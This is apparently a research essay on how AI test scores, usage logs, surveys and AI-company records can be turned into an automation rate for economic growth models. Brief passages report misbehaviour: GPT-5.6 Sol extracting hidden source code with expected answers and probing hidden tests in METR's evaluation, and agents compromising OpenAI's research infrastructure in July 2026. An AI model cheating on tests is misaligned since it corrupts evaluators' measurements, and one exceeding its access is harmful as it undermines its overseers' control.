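The figures for Opus come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought this was much too low, because the horizon had more than doubled between two models released two and a half months apart.

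METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and considered none of the three estimates robust. The model had extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer to one task, and in another case had used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly.

The test also has too few difficult tasks. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

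The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

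A steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) estimates how difficult tasks of each length are for AI and finds almost no difference between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises with length again. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in time horizons may have come from AI passing through the range where longer tasks are barely harder.

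METR expanded the test in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, which include much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers train AI most effectively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so this weakness is roughly what one would expect from Acemoglu's argument about hard tasks.

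Converting a time horizon into the share of tasks automated (β) requires knowing how long all the tasks in the economy take and assuming that longer tasks are harder for AI. A test of freelance work gives a way to check that assumption.

### Office work and freelance projects

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work than METR's test. It includes 44 occupations, about five from each of the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. These are the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each sector. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck from a set of files. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

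For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the experts rated the AI's work as better or equally good. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 13.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6 percent in 2025.

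A score of 47.6 percent measures how AI work fares in comparisons, not the share of tasks AI can do. Two equally good accountants compared on the same test would each win about half the time, even though both can do the whole job. AI work may still be usable when it loses a comparison, and an AI that usually wins may occasionally make a disastrous mistake.

Recent GDPval results are of little use for measuring automation. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the same tasks but compares AI systems with one another, rating them with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with 1,890 points. This rating shows how it compares with other models, but not how often its work would satisfy an employer.

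*Remote Labor Index* comes closer to measuring automation by testing AI on paid freelance work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought completed projects from freelancers, mostly through the website Upwork, and gave AI the original instructions and files. The 240 projects include product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. Trained evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

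| System | Projects completed to a client's standard |
|---|---|
| Best system at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The last three scores appear in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update that the newsletter Import AI (2026) dates to July. The evaluators' work is slow and expensive, so the researchers also built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge ranked new models in roughly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, almost three times too high. One reason is that a judge has to open each file in professional software to notice problems. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape.

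The freelance results don't support converting time horizons into a share of tasks that AI can do. Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, and half of the freelance projects took people less than 11.5 hours. If length determined difficulty, Opus 4.6 would have completed about half of the projects, but it completed 4 percent. The Center for AI Safety found that the success rate does not fall as projects get longer. AI still can't transcribe music, which a trained musician can do quickly, but it can do some programming in minutes that would take a person hours.

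The two tests of professional work also give very different results. In the autumn of 2025, the best score was 47.6 percent on GDPval and 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, which are longer and require more specialised software, and its standard is a client's approval rather than winning a comparison, as in GDPval. But both are reasonable samples of digital work, and using them to measure β would have given answers that differed by a factor of 19. The choice of tasks matters at least as much here as in ChatGPT's history of automation.

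### A few tasks at a time, or many at once

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group tested the largest set of tasks so far in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They used GPT-4 to select O\*NET tasks for which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10 percent. They wrote about 12,000 examples of 6,648 tasks and gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means that a manager could use the answer without edits.

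Across all models, 60 percent of answers met this standard, 50 percent were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent were better. On 90-minute tasks, leading models improved from about 60 percent in spring 2024 to just over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

Mertens and colleagues describe two ways in which AI could improve. In a "crashing wave", AI fails at nearly all tasks of a certain difficulty until a small improvement lets it succeed at nearly all of them. In a "rising tide", it improves gradually at all tasks together. The two differ in how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues find that the success rate falls from 60 to 53 percent when a task is ten times as long. With the slope they calculate from METR's data, it would fall to 34 percent. They conclude that AI progress across most office work looks like a rising tide, while progress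 on METR's software tasks looks more like a crashing wave.

Either pattern could make x uneven. With waves, x depends on how many tasks are at the difficulty AI has just reached. It stays constant only if task difficulty follows something like Korinek and Suh's Pareto distribution, and it rises sharply wherever many tasks are similarly difficult. A rising tide seems more gradual, and Mertens and colleagues argue that it gives workers and governments several years to adapt, but whether it does depends on when employers consider AI good enough.

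Suppose employers hand over a task once AI succeeds 95 percent of the time. In the spring of 2024, success rates ranged from 67 percent on the shortest tasks in the sample to 44 percent on the longest. If progress continues at the measured pace, the shortest tasks will reach 95 percent in late 2029 and the longest around the start of 2032. After years with almost no automation, almost all of these tasks would be automated within about two and a half years. The less success rates vary with task length, the closer together these dates are, so gradual improvement in AI's abilities could lead to sudden automation.

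This extreme case assumes that AI has the same chance of success on every task of a given length, but METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that the chance varies. On tasks that take people between one and a half and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If office tasks are similar, AI already does some of them reliably, and automation could proceed much more smoothly. An average success rate of 60 percent is compatible with both uniform and varying chances of success. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving the same model each task many times, and they would learn more about x this way than by adding another thousand tasks.

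### From test scores to an automation rate

When researchers test successive systems on the same tasks, they can calculate x in the same way as for past automation. The share of tasks that AI fails takes the place of the share that people still do:

x = 1 − (later failure rate / earlier failure rate)^(1/years)

On the Remote Labor Index, the failure rate fell from 97.5 to 84.2 percent in about eight months, a proportional decline (x) of 20 percent a year. With only 240 projects, sampling error in the latest score alone means the decline could be between 13 and 26 percent a year. Part of the improvement also came from better software around the models, including a second AI that criticised the work before submission, and from a budget of up to $150 per project.

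| Test | Change in score | Implied x, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 15.8% in 8 months | 20% |
| MIT FutureTech | Failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years | 22–27% |
| GDPval | 13.7% to 47.6% in 15 months | 33% |
| For comparison: US private business since 1950 | Jones and Tonetti's estimate | 1.7% |

The GDPval figure is the least meaningful because a win rate isn't a share of tasks. Still, the three rates are much closer together than the scores, and all are more than ten times the historical rate.

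These rates measure improvement on selected digital work, which is unlike most of the economy's remaining tasks. Suppose projects like those in the Remote Labor Index make up a tenth of the work that people still do. If AI took over 20 percent of them in a year, firms adopted it immediately and nothing else changed, x for the whole economy would be 2 percent, barely above the historical average. AI would have to make similar progress across perhaps half of all remaining work for x to reach 10 percent a year, about the point at which Korinek and Suh find that investment can't keep up.

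These scores do not yet support the assumption that x is constant. Opus 4.6 came out roughly halfway between the launch of the Remote Labor Index and the July update. In the first half of that period x was about 5 percent a year, and in the second half about 30 percent. The first figure reflects only four additional projects, so it could easily be far off, but one would expect x to rise near the bottom of an S-curve.

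The date of near-complete automation depends heavily on the choice of curve. If x stays at 20 percent a year, AI completes 90 percent of the projects in early 2036. An S-curve through the same two scores reaches 90 percent in the autumn of 2027. Unlike the historical record, this test can quickly distinguish the two curves. A system tested in December 2026 should score about 23 percent if x is constant and about 39 percent on the S-curve, a large enough gap to detect with 240 projects. Neither result would show what happens to the last 10 percent of projects.

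Mertens and colleagues use an S-curve to forecast that AI will complete 88 to 97 percent of text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard by 2030. They call this an upper bound because computing power may not keep growing as fast. They also warn that other curves could give quite different dates for reaching high success rates, although one alternative they tried gave similar results.

### What an employer would need

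All of these tests select tasks that are practical to grade. METR's original test uses only tasks whose results a computer can score. GDPval leaves out tasks that involve proprietary software, personal data, conversations with colleagues or much unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, projects that require talking to the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mertens and colleagues include the written side of trades such as repair and construction, but not the repairs themselves.

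The selection of tasks does not always favour AI, since the Remote Labor Index also leaves out back-end programming, which AI does well. But the tests contain hardly any of the care work and skilled manual work that is likely to be automated last, so they provide little information about the tasks that are hardest for AI.

Test instructions are also clearer than most instructions at work. Each GDPval task comes with the files and background it needs, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that AI did worse with less context. In an ordinary job, finding out what the client wants and who has the right figures can take as long as the work itself. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval and the Remote Labor Index for Epoch AI. Brand and Burnham expect AI with higher scores to be more useful, but they don't think even very high scores would mean that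 AI could do a digital job from start to finish.

Reliability is the other obstacle. A model that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks completes a chain of ten without a mistake only 35 percent of the time, if its errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Most published scores are well below 90 percent. In the MIT data up to late 2025, leading models reached an 80 percent success rate only on tasks that take people about five minutes or less.

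Employers can still benefit from an unreliable AI system if checking its work takes little time. Suppose an expert needs seven hours for a task, lets AI try first, spends an hour checking the result and redoes the work whenever it isn't good enough. At a success rate of 48 percent, the average time falls to 4.6 hours, a saving of about a third. For an 11.5-hour freelance project with a success rate of 16 percent, the same arrangement saves only about 7 percent. In both cases a person remains responsible for every task, so a measure that counts only tasks done without human involvement would show no automation.

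## Which tasks are being handed to AI

When employers hand tasks to AI, evidence appears in AI companies' logs, official surveys and eventually hiring figures. These records concern the use date, when people start relying on AI for a task, rather than the capability date. They were not designed to measure the automated share of tasks (β) or the automation rate (x), so researchers have to infer both.

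### Conversations sorted by task

Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on conversations with its Claude models, provides some of the most detailed records of the tasks people hand to AI. Claude matches each sampled conversation to the O\*NET task it most resembles, and Anthropic links that task to the occupation whose workers usually do it. A request to find the error in a spreadsheet formula might therefore count as a bookkeeper's task, even if the person who typed it has a different job.

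A conversation counts as automated if the user hands over the task with little or no further input. "Translate this document" qualifies, and so does a request to edit an email followed by a request to make it more casual. The automated share of conversations was 43 percent in the first edition, from February 2025. It rose to 49 percent in August 2025 and fell to 45 percent in November, the month that Anthropic (2026) covered in its January edition. The fall is much more likely to reflect a change in the mix of users, requests and product features than people taking tasks back from AI, so the share probably does not measure β.

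Comparing editions has since become harder. Anthropic took its next sample from a single week in February 2026, and now samples continuously. Many of the longest tasks have also moved from the chat window to Claude Code, an agent for programming, and Cowork, an agent for office work. (An agent is an AI that carries out a task over many steps, using software as it goes.)

People leave more to Claude's judgement in some products than in others. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) rated this on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code averaged 0.37 points more than chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of work. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code sessions run on the strongest models far more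 often, but the difference was still 0.26 points among conversations with the mid-range Sonnet models. So people can hand over considerably more work even if the AI doesn't improve.

#### What a match leaves out

A match between a conversation and a task shows that somebody used Claude for something like that task, but not how often people still do it without AI. If one accountant in a thousand reconciles accounts with Claude, the task appears in the logs, which contain nothing about the other 999 accountants.

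The user may not be at work. By Anthropic's count, about 35 percent of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays are personal, and just under half on weekends. Anthropic also can't see what the user does with a document after the conversation ends. The user might send it to a client, rewrite it or throw it away.

The number of sessions is also a poor measure of the amount of work. In a study of how scientists use Claude, data analysis made up 33.7 percent of Claude sessions and 48.1 percent of Claude Code sessions, but only an estimated 27.6 percent of researchers' time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Using sessions as weights would overstate how much of a scientist's work involves AI.

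Some published trends can only go up. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36 percent of occupations, and a year later it reported 49 percent. The second figure pools data from all editions of the report up to that point, so a task that somebody tried once in 2025 still counts even if nobody tries it again.

The logs contain some evidence on whether AI replaces human effort within a task. In work matched to the best-paid third of occupations, Claude writes 1.34 times as much per turn as in the worst-paid third, but users also take 1.53 times as many turns. The best-paid work therefore still involves a lot of human attention, at least during the conversation.

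#### What users believe

Anthropic also linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their logs. More than a third predict that AI will be able to do most or all of their work a year from now. The respondents are an unusual group, since 30 percent work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US employees.

Across occupations, users believe AI can do more of their work than the logs show Claude doing, but less than exposure ratings like those of Tyna Eloundou and colleagues would suggest. Use lagging behind ability would produce this ordering, but so could heavy users answering the survey, as Anthropic mentions.

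People in highly exposed occupations expect AI to take on about the same additional share of their tasks over the next year as everyone else does. Software engineers and construction managers, for example, expect similar increases. Anthropic considers this consistent with the "rising tide" of Mertens and colleagues. Another possible explanation is that most people don't know how fast AI is improving at their own job in particular, so they rely on the same general impression of its progress.

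### Firms and hiring

Official surveys aren't limited to one company's customers. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI to produce goods or services. The share that did rose from 3.7 percent in the autumn of 2023 to 9.7 percent in August 2025. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 13.5 percent of firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025. The two surveys define AI differently, so the gap between them doesn't show that Europe is ahead.

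Adoption has probably sped up since then, at least in programming. Programmers store and share code on the website GitHub, and the proportion of projects there with signs of coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

These surveys count a firm as an AI user whether it has handed over one task or fifty. If a tenth of firms used AI, and each had handed over a tenth of its tasks, AI would be doing about 1 percent of the work. The surveys are useful for checking claims that β has already jumped, but they can't measure β.

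Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) suggests why adoption takes time. Its researchers held 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude and heard about reduced hiring but few layoffs. The most valuable uses often required the company to reorganise roles and workplaces around AI, which takes much longer than getting access to a better model. Factories in the 1890s likewise gained more from reorganising work than from powered machinery.

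#### Studies that find an effect, and studies that don't

Reduced hiring also appears in employment data. A Stanford University study of payroll records found that employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to other workers (Fortune, 2025). Later research, reported by IO+, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. It did find that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 find jobs in exposed occupations fell by roughly 14 percent, or about half a percentage point. That result is barely statistically significant, and the research found no similar drop among workers over 25.

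In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked administrative records to surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. Two years after the release of ChatGPT, they found essentially no effect on earnings or working hours, and could rule out average effects of more than about 2 percent.

These results can be reconciled. The Danish study measures what happened to workers who already had jobs, while the American ones find an effect mainly among people trying to get their first. A firm that needs less junior work can stop hiring juniors without changing anyone's current pay. But the American findings have other possible causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily in the two years before, so young programmers might have struggled even without ChatGPT.

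Even if AI caused the whole 13 percent decline, it did not necessarily take over 13 percent of the tasks. Employment also depends on demand, which is why the number of weavers grew in the nineteenth century even as their work was automated. Employers may also cut hiring before AI can do the work, because they expect it to do so next year. Employment figures are therefore much more useful for knowing whom automation hurts than for calculating x.

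### Experiments with programmers

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. To isolate the effect of AI, METR chose at random which tasks they could use it on. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

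The trial is old by now, and its speed estimate applies only to expert programmers using the tools of early 2025. Its finding that the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed is still relevant. If professionals can be wrong about even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, surveys that ask people how much AI helps them need to be backed by other evidence.

METR (2026) published newer data in February. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited developers 4 percent less. Both estimates are consistent with no effect. METR thought both probably understated the time saved, because between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. This problem will get worse as people come to depend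 on AI, and such trials will be especially hard to run inside an AI company.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces the gains from several generations of coding tools through to released products. The gains were large for writing code but smaller for released products, because people still had to do the other steps. In four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage didn't rise.

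Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This is more direct evidence than the capital-labour estimates behind Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. If coding and the other steps matter equally, and AI multiplies the amount of code by eight while people do as much of everything else as before, a σ of 0.25 means that output rises by 26 percent, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing more.

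The estimate supports weak links in one industry over a short period. Programmers who no longer write much code can spend the time on design and testing. If they had spent half of their time coding and moved all of that time to the other steps, output could rise by about 150 percent instead of 26. Teams need time to make that change, so the long-run σ may be higher than 0.25.

### Inside the AI companies

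In the timeline models, automation comes first in AI research, and Thomas Kwa's model assumes no delay there between AI being able to do a task and being used for it. Since the spring of 2026, several AI companies have published figures on their own work, which differ on how far automation has gone.

#### Code that AI writes and people steer

AI wrote 25 percent of new code at Google in October 2024, 50 percent in the autumn of 2025 and 75 percent in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers review this code. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* nevertheless found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components were becoming automated, but people remained involved. The news site Decrypt reported from the same document that about 88 percent of code changes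 still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that Google's internal index of AI capabilities had risen steadily.

β for programming at Google is about 75 percent if one counts code that AI wrote, and about 12 percent if one counts only changes that needed no human steering or contribution. The two figures are from different months of 2026, but that probably explains little of the gap. The broader definition is closer to Jones and Tonetti's model, which counts a tractor with a driver as automation, while the narrower one is closer to the definition they gave ChatGPT for the history of automation, which excludes it.

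At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October finding, which attributed the latest model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. Something may have changed within weeks, or the two statements may reflect different standards for what counts as major. For now, the October report deserves more weight because it drew on an index.

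#### Hours of agents and hours of people

OpenAI and Anthropic both compare how long their agents run with how long their staff work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday, up from less than one before June. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' hours outnumbered employees' by six to one in August.

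Agent hours do not show that agents do six sevenths of the work at Anthropic, because an hour of agent time is cheap, several agents can run at once, and a researcher who wants the best of four attempts will start all four. OpenAI's median researcher now uses more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth each use more than $7,000, but there is no suggestion that the top tenth produce ten times as much research.

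OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a list of AI research tasks from Epoch AI. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were also giving technical help and monitoring training runs. Traffic had also fallen in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for help. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output. This breakdown is a better guide to automation than hours are because it shows which kinds of work agents have started doing, though not how much of each kind people still do.

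Limited human attention seems to hold the agents back. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that at Anthropic, 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input, and the median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. They also find that Anthropic is hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, a pattern that also appears in the wider employment data.

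This is what a weak link should look like in practice. Agents have become plentiful, so the scarce input is the person who decides what they should do and checks whether they did it.

#### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa starts from a very similar figure to estimate that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. If researchers used to spend half of their time on code, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between code and other research work is one, then eight times as much code means √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

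The gain of 2.8 assumes that every line of code is equally valuable. But AI tends to write longer code for the same purpose, and people ask it for small tools they would not have bothered to write themselves. If only a third of today's code is as valuable as the old code and the rest is worthless, the gain falls to 1.6.

The eightfold increase is also hard to reconcile with a σ of 0.25, which would mean that research needs code and other work in nearly fixed proportions. Researchers who divided their time sensibly would then produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding about 270 times as fast, and they would spend less than 2 percent of their time coding. Either σ is much higher at Anthropic than in the software industry as a whole, or a good deal of the extra code adds little to research. The second explanation seems more likely, and Demirer and colleagues' finding on apps that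 few people use supports it.

#### The pace of progress

If automation matters for AI timelines, it should eventually make AI improve faster. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether it does. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. Faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration.

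The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

The estimate can still be compared with Kwa's model. On the simplified path from that model, AI does about 56 percent of AI research tasks in October 2026. Researchers then get through 2.3 times as much work, which speeds up research by 8 to 33 percent with Kwa's parameters. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI has sped up progress by 80 percent. In the model, AI would have to do at least 81 percent of research tasks to produce that speedup, and on the simplified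 path it doesn't reach that level until early 2028. If progress is actually 1.4 times as fast, AI's 80 percent share of the increase is a speedup of about 32 percent, which is just within the model's range for October 2026.

METR's evidence is therefore compatible with automation being either on the model's schedule or more than a year ahead of it. A third possibility is that research labour matters more than Kwa assumed, which would bring later milestones forward without any change in β.

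Staff surveys don't help much in choosing between these. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and question framing, and partly because METR's own research had found that people answer such questions badly. The same criticism applies to the dates from AI Futures Project's uplift method, which relies on such surveys.

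### Is there an automation rate in these records?

The formula that turns test scores into a rate also works on records of use, with the failure rate replaced by the share of an activity that AI doesn't yet do. The table applies this formula to four of the series above.

| Record | Change | Yearly fall in the remaining share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses that use AI | 3.7% to 9.7%, autumn 2023 to August 2025 | 3% |
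| Claude conversations that count as automated | 43% to 45%, early 2025 to November 2025 | 4% |
| New code at Google that AI writes | 25% to 50%, October 2024 to autumn 2025 | 33% |
| Agents' share of all hours in OpenAI's research organisation | about 50% to 76%, June to mid-August 2026 | over 95% |

These four series count firms, conversations, lines of code and hours of running time, respectively. None of them measures x, which requires a fixed list of tasks and a record of who does each one. The range from 3 percent to over 95 percent comes mostly from the choice of unit, not from how fast AI is spreading. Someone could accurately cite one of these series to argue for either slow or fast automation.

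Google's 88 percent is the most promising figure, because it covers a defined unit of work and is based on whether a person was involved. But it has been measured only once. If the figure were 70 percent in October 2027, x for code changes at Google would be 20 percent a year. Even then, a code change is not a fixed task, so the percentage could fall without engineers doing any less, for example if people started making many small changes that need no steering.

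*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal usage data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Mowshowitz and Todd both think this agrees with other methods. But the Remote Labor Index showed that such dates depend heavily on the curve fitted to a short series. The last tasks to be automated are also ones like choosing what to work on, and OpenAI's records show agents doing very little of that. The extrapolation is best read as what would happen if setting research priorities proved as easy to hand over as coding.

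Companies have begun to publish more suitable measures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking several measures, including how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, included researchers' time and the use of agents relative to the cost of human labour. The capital share is especially useful because it has a direct counterpart in the growth models.

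### What follows from the gap between ability and use

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, estimated in March 2026 that language models could in principle speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, and that Claude was in use for 33 percent. The problems with the underlying ratings and logs affect both estimates. The 94 percent includes tasks that AI only makes faster, and people may use another company's AI for some of the tasks for which Claude was not in use. Yet these occupations adopted AI first, so the gap between potential and actual use is unlikely to be proportionally small in other occupations.

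A gap of this kind is a backlog of tasks that AI can do but firms have not yet handed over, and it means x can be high even when AI is not improving. Suppose that AI can do 30 of the 100 tasks that people used to do, and firms use it for 5. AI then stops improving, but each year firms hand over a fifth of the remaining backlog. In the first year they hand over 5 of the 95 tasks that people still do, an automation rate of 5.3 percent, about three times the historical average. After five years AI does about 22 tasks. An economist who assumed that firms use AI for everything it can do would wrongly conclude that AI had improved quickly throughout.

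It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overlook a jump in what AI can do. If AI became able to do another 30 tasks tomorrow and firms needed a few years to reorganise, x would hardly move at first. The backlog would double while usage statistics showed only steady automation.

Models that merge the two dates, as Epoch AI's GATE does, are therefore likely to put the growth date too early even if they are right about AI. The size of the error depends on the length of the delay. If the delay is fixed at ten years, β in use follows the same path as β in ability ten years later, and the automation rate is the same. If the delay shrinks over time, use catches up with ability, and for a while x is higher than it ever was for ability. Claude Code suggests how this might happen, since people delegated more to the same models through it than through chat because it was more convenient.

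Jones and Tonetti's rate of 1.7 percent a year describes work that machines had taken over, so it includes the delays in adopting earlier technologies. The rate of 20 to 33 percent a year from capability tests does not include such delays. A growth model that replaces the first rate with the second assumes that AI will both improve faster and spread faster than tractors and computers did, and the two assumptions need separate evidence.

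AI companies have the smallest gap, but it isn't zero and can also widen. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service in which training ran, restored it with heavy restrictions and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August, signs that its new Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions, and the computing power for experiments with Astra-class models fell by another 59 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the lost computing power, so research continued, but with weaker AI than the company had. Kwa's model has no term for companies choosing not to automate tasks that they could.

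## What data would improve the models

A yearly record of whether people or machines do each task on a fixed list would give the automation rate (x) directly, and it would help estimate most of the other quantities that economists have to assume in growth models. Some of these quantities matter much more than others, and one may be impossible to measure.

### The gaps, in order of importance

This ranking reflects how much a better figure would improve forecasts for the next few decades.

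| Rank | Missing quantity | What depends on it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automation rate by sector and year | Nearly every projection of growth | ChatGPT's estimates for US private business and five industries |
| 2 | Link from capability to automation | Whether high test scores lead to growth within years or decades | Tests and usage records that cover different tasks |
| 3 | Elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) | How much output rises when machines do part of the work | Upper limits from capital and labour data, and a few direct estimates |
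| 4 | Arrival of new tasks | How fast the work left for people shrinks | Job titles that have appeared since 1940 |
| 5 | Order in which machines take over tasks | How much of past growth came from automation | Moravec's paradox, but no data |
| 6 | Share of tasks that people will always do | Whether growth eventually explodes or fades | None |

The automation rate is the most important quantity to measure, because halving it changes Jones and Tonetti's projection from rising long-run growth to falling growth. The five industries they study don't include health care, education or construction, which contain many of the tasks that seem hardest to automate.

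Data on how capability leads to automation are nearly as important. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that GPT-5.2 reached parity with professionals on GDPval while AI's economic effects remained muted. To explain that gap, researchers would need to test AI on tasks from many fields and track how much workplaces use it for those same tasks. Mertens and colleagues found that models gave usable answers to 50 percent of legal tasks but 69 percent of the text-based tasks in installation, maintenance and repair. In about half of the job families, longer tasks weren't measurably harder for AI, so a rule that converts task length into automation in one field may fail in another.

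The same automation rate can reduce the number of human tasks by different amounts, depending on how many new ones appear. Suppose people do 1,000 tasks, machines take over 20 of them in a year and 12 new human tasks appear. The automation rate for the original tasks is 2 percent, but the number of human tasks falls by only 0.8 percent. Counting the new tasks requires more than records of new job titles, because people with old job titles take on new tasks too.

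The share of tasks that people will always do comes last because it can barely be estimated from data on past automation. Researchers could still record whether people do each remaining task because machines can't, because machines cost too much, because the law requires a person, or because customers prefer one. If most of the remaining tasks were left to people because of the law or customers' preferences, better AI alone would not automate them, though a change in either might lead to their automation.

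### Following the same tasks over time

A panel survey returns to the same subjects. Here the subjects would be tasks at particular workplaces, such as checking suppliers' invoices at one hospital, since a machine may do this at one hospital and a person at another. The survey would choose workplaces from every sector, ask workers what they did in the past week and match their answers to standard task descriptions such as those in O\*NET. It should include care, manual work and conversations with clients, which AI tests usually leave out. Mertens and colleagues had people experienced in each job confirm that the examples were realistic and representative, and a panel could do the same.

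Because x is a fraction of the tasks that people still do, the panel could start with today's human tasks. Researchers would not have to decide which tasks existed in 1950 or what share had already been automated.

#### Weights

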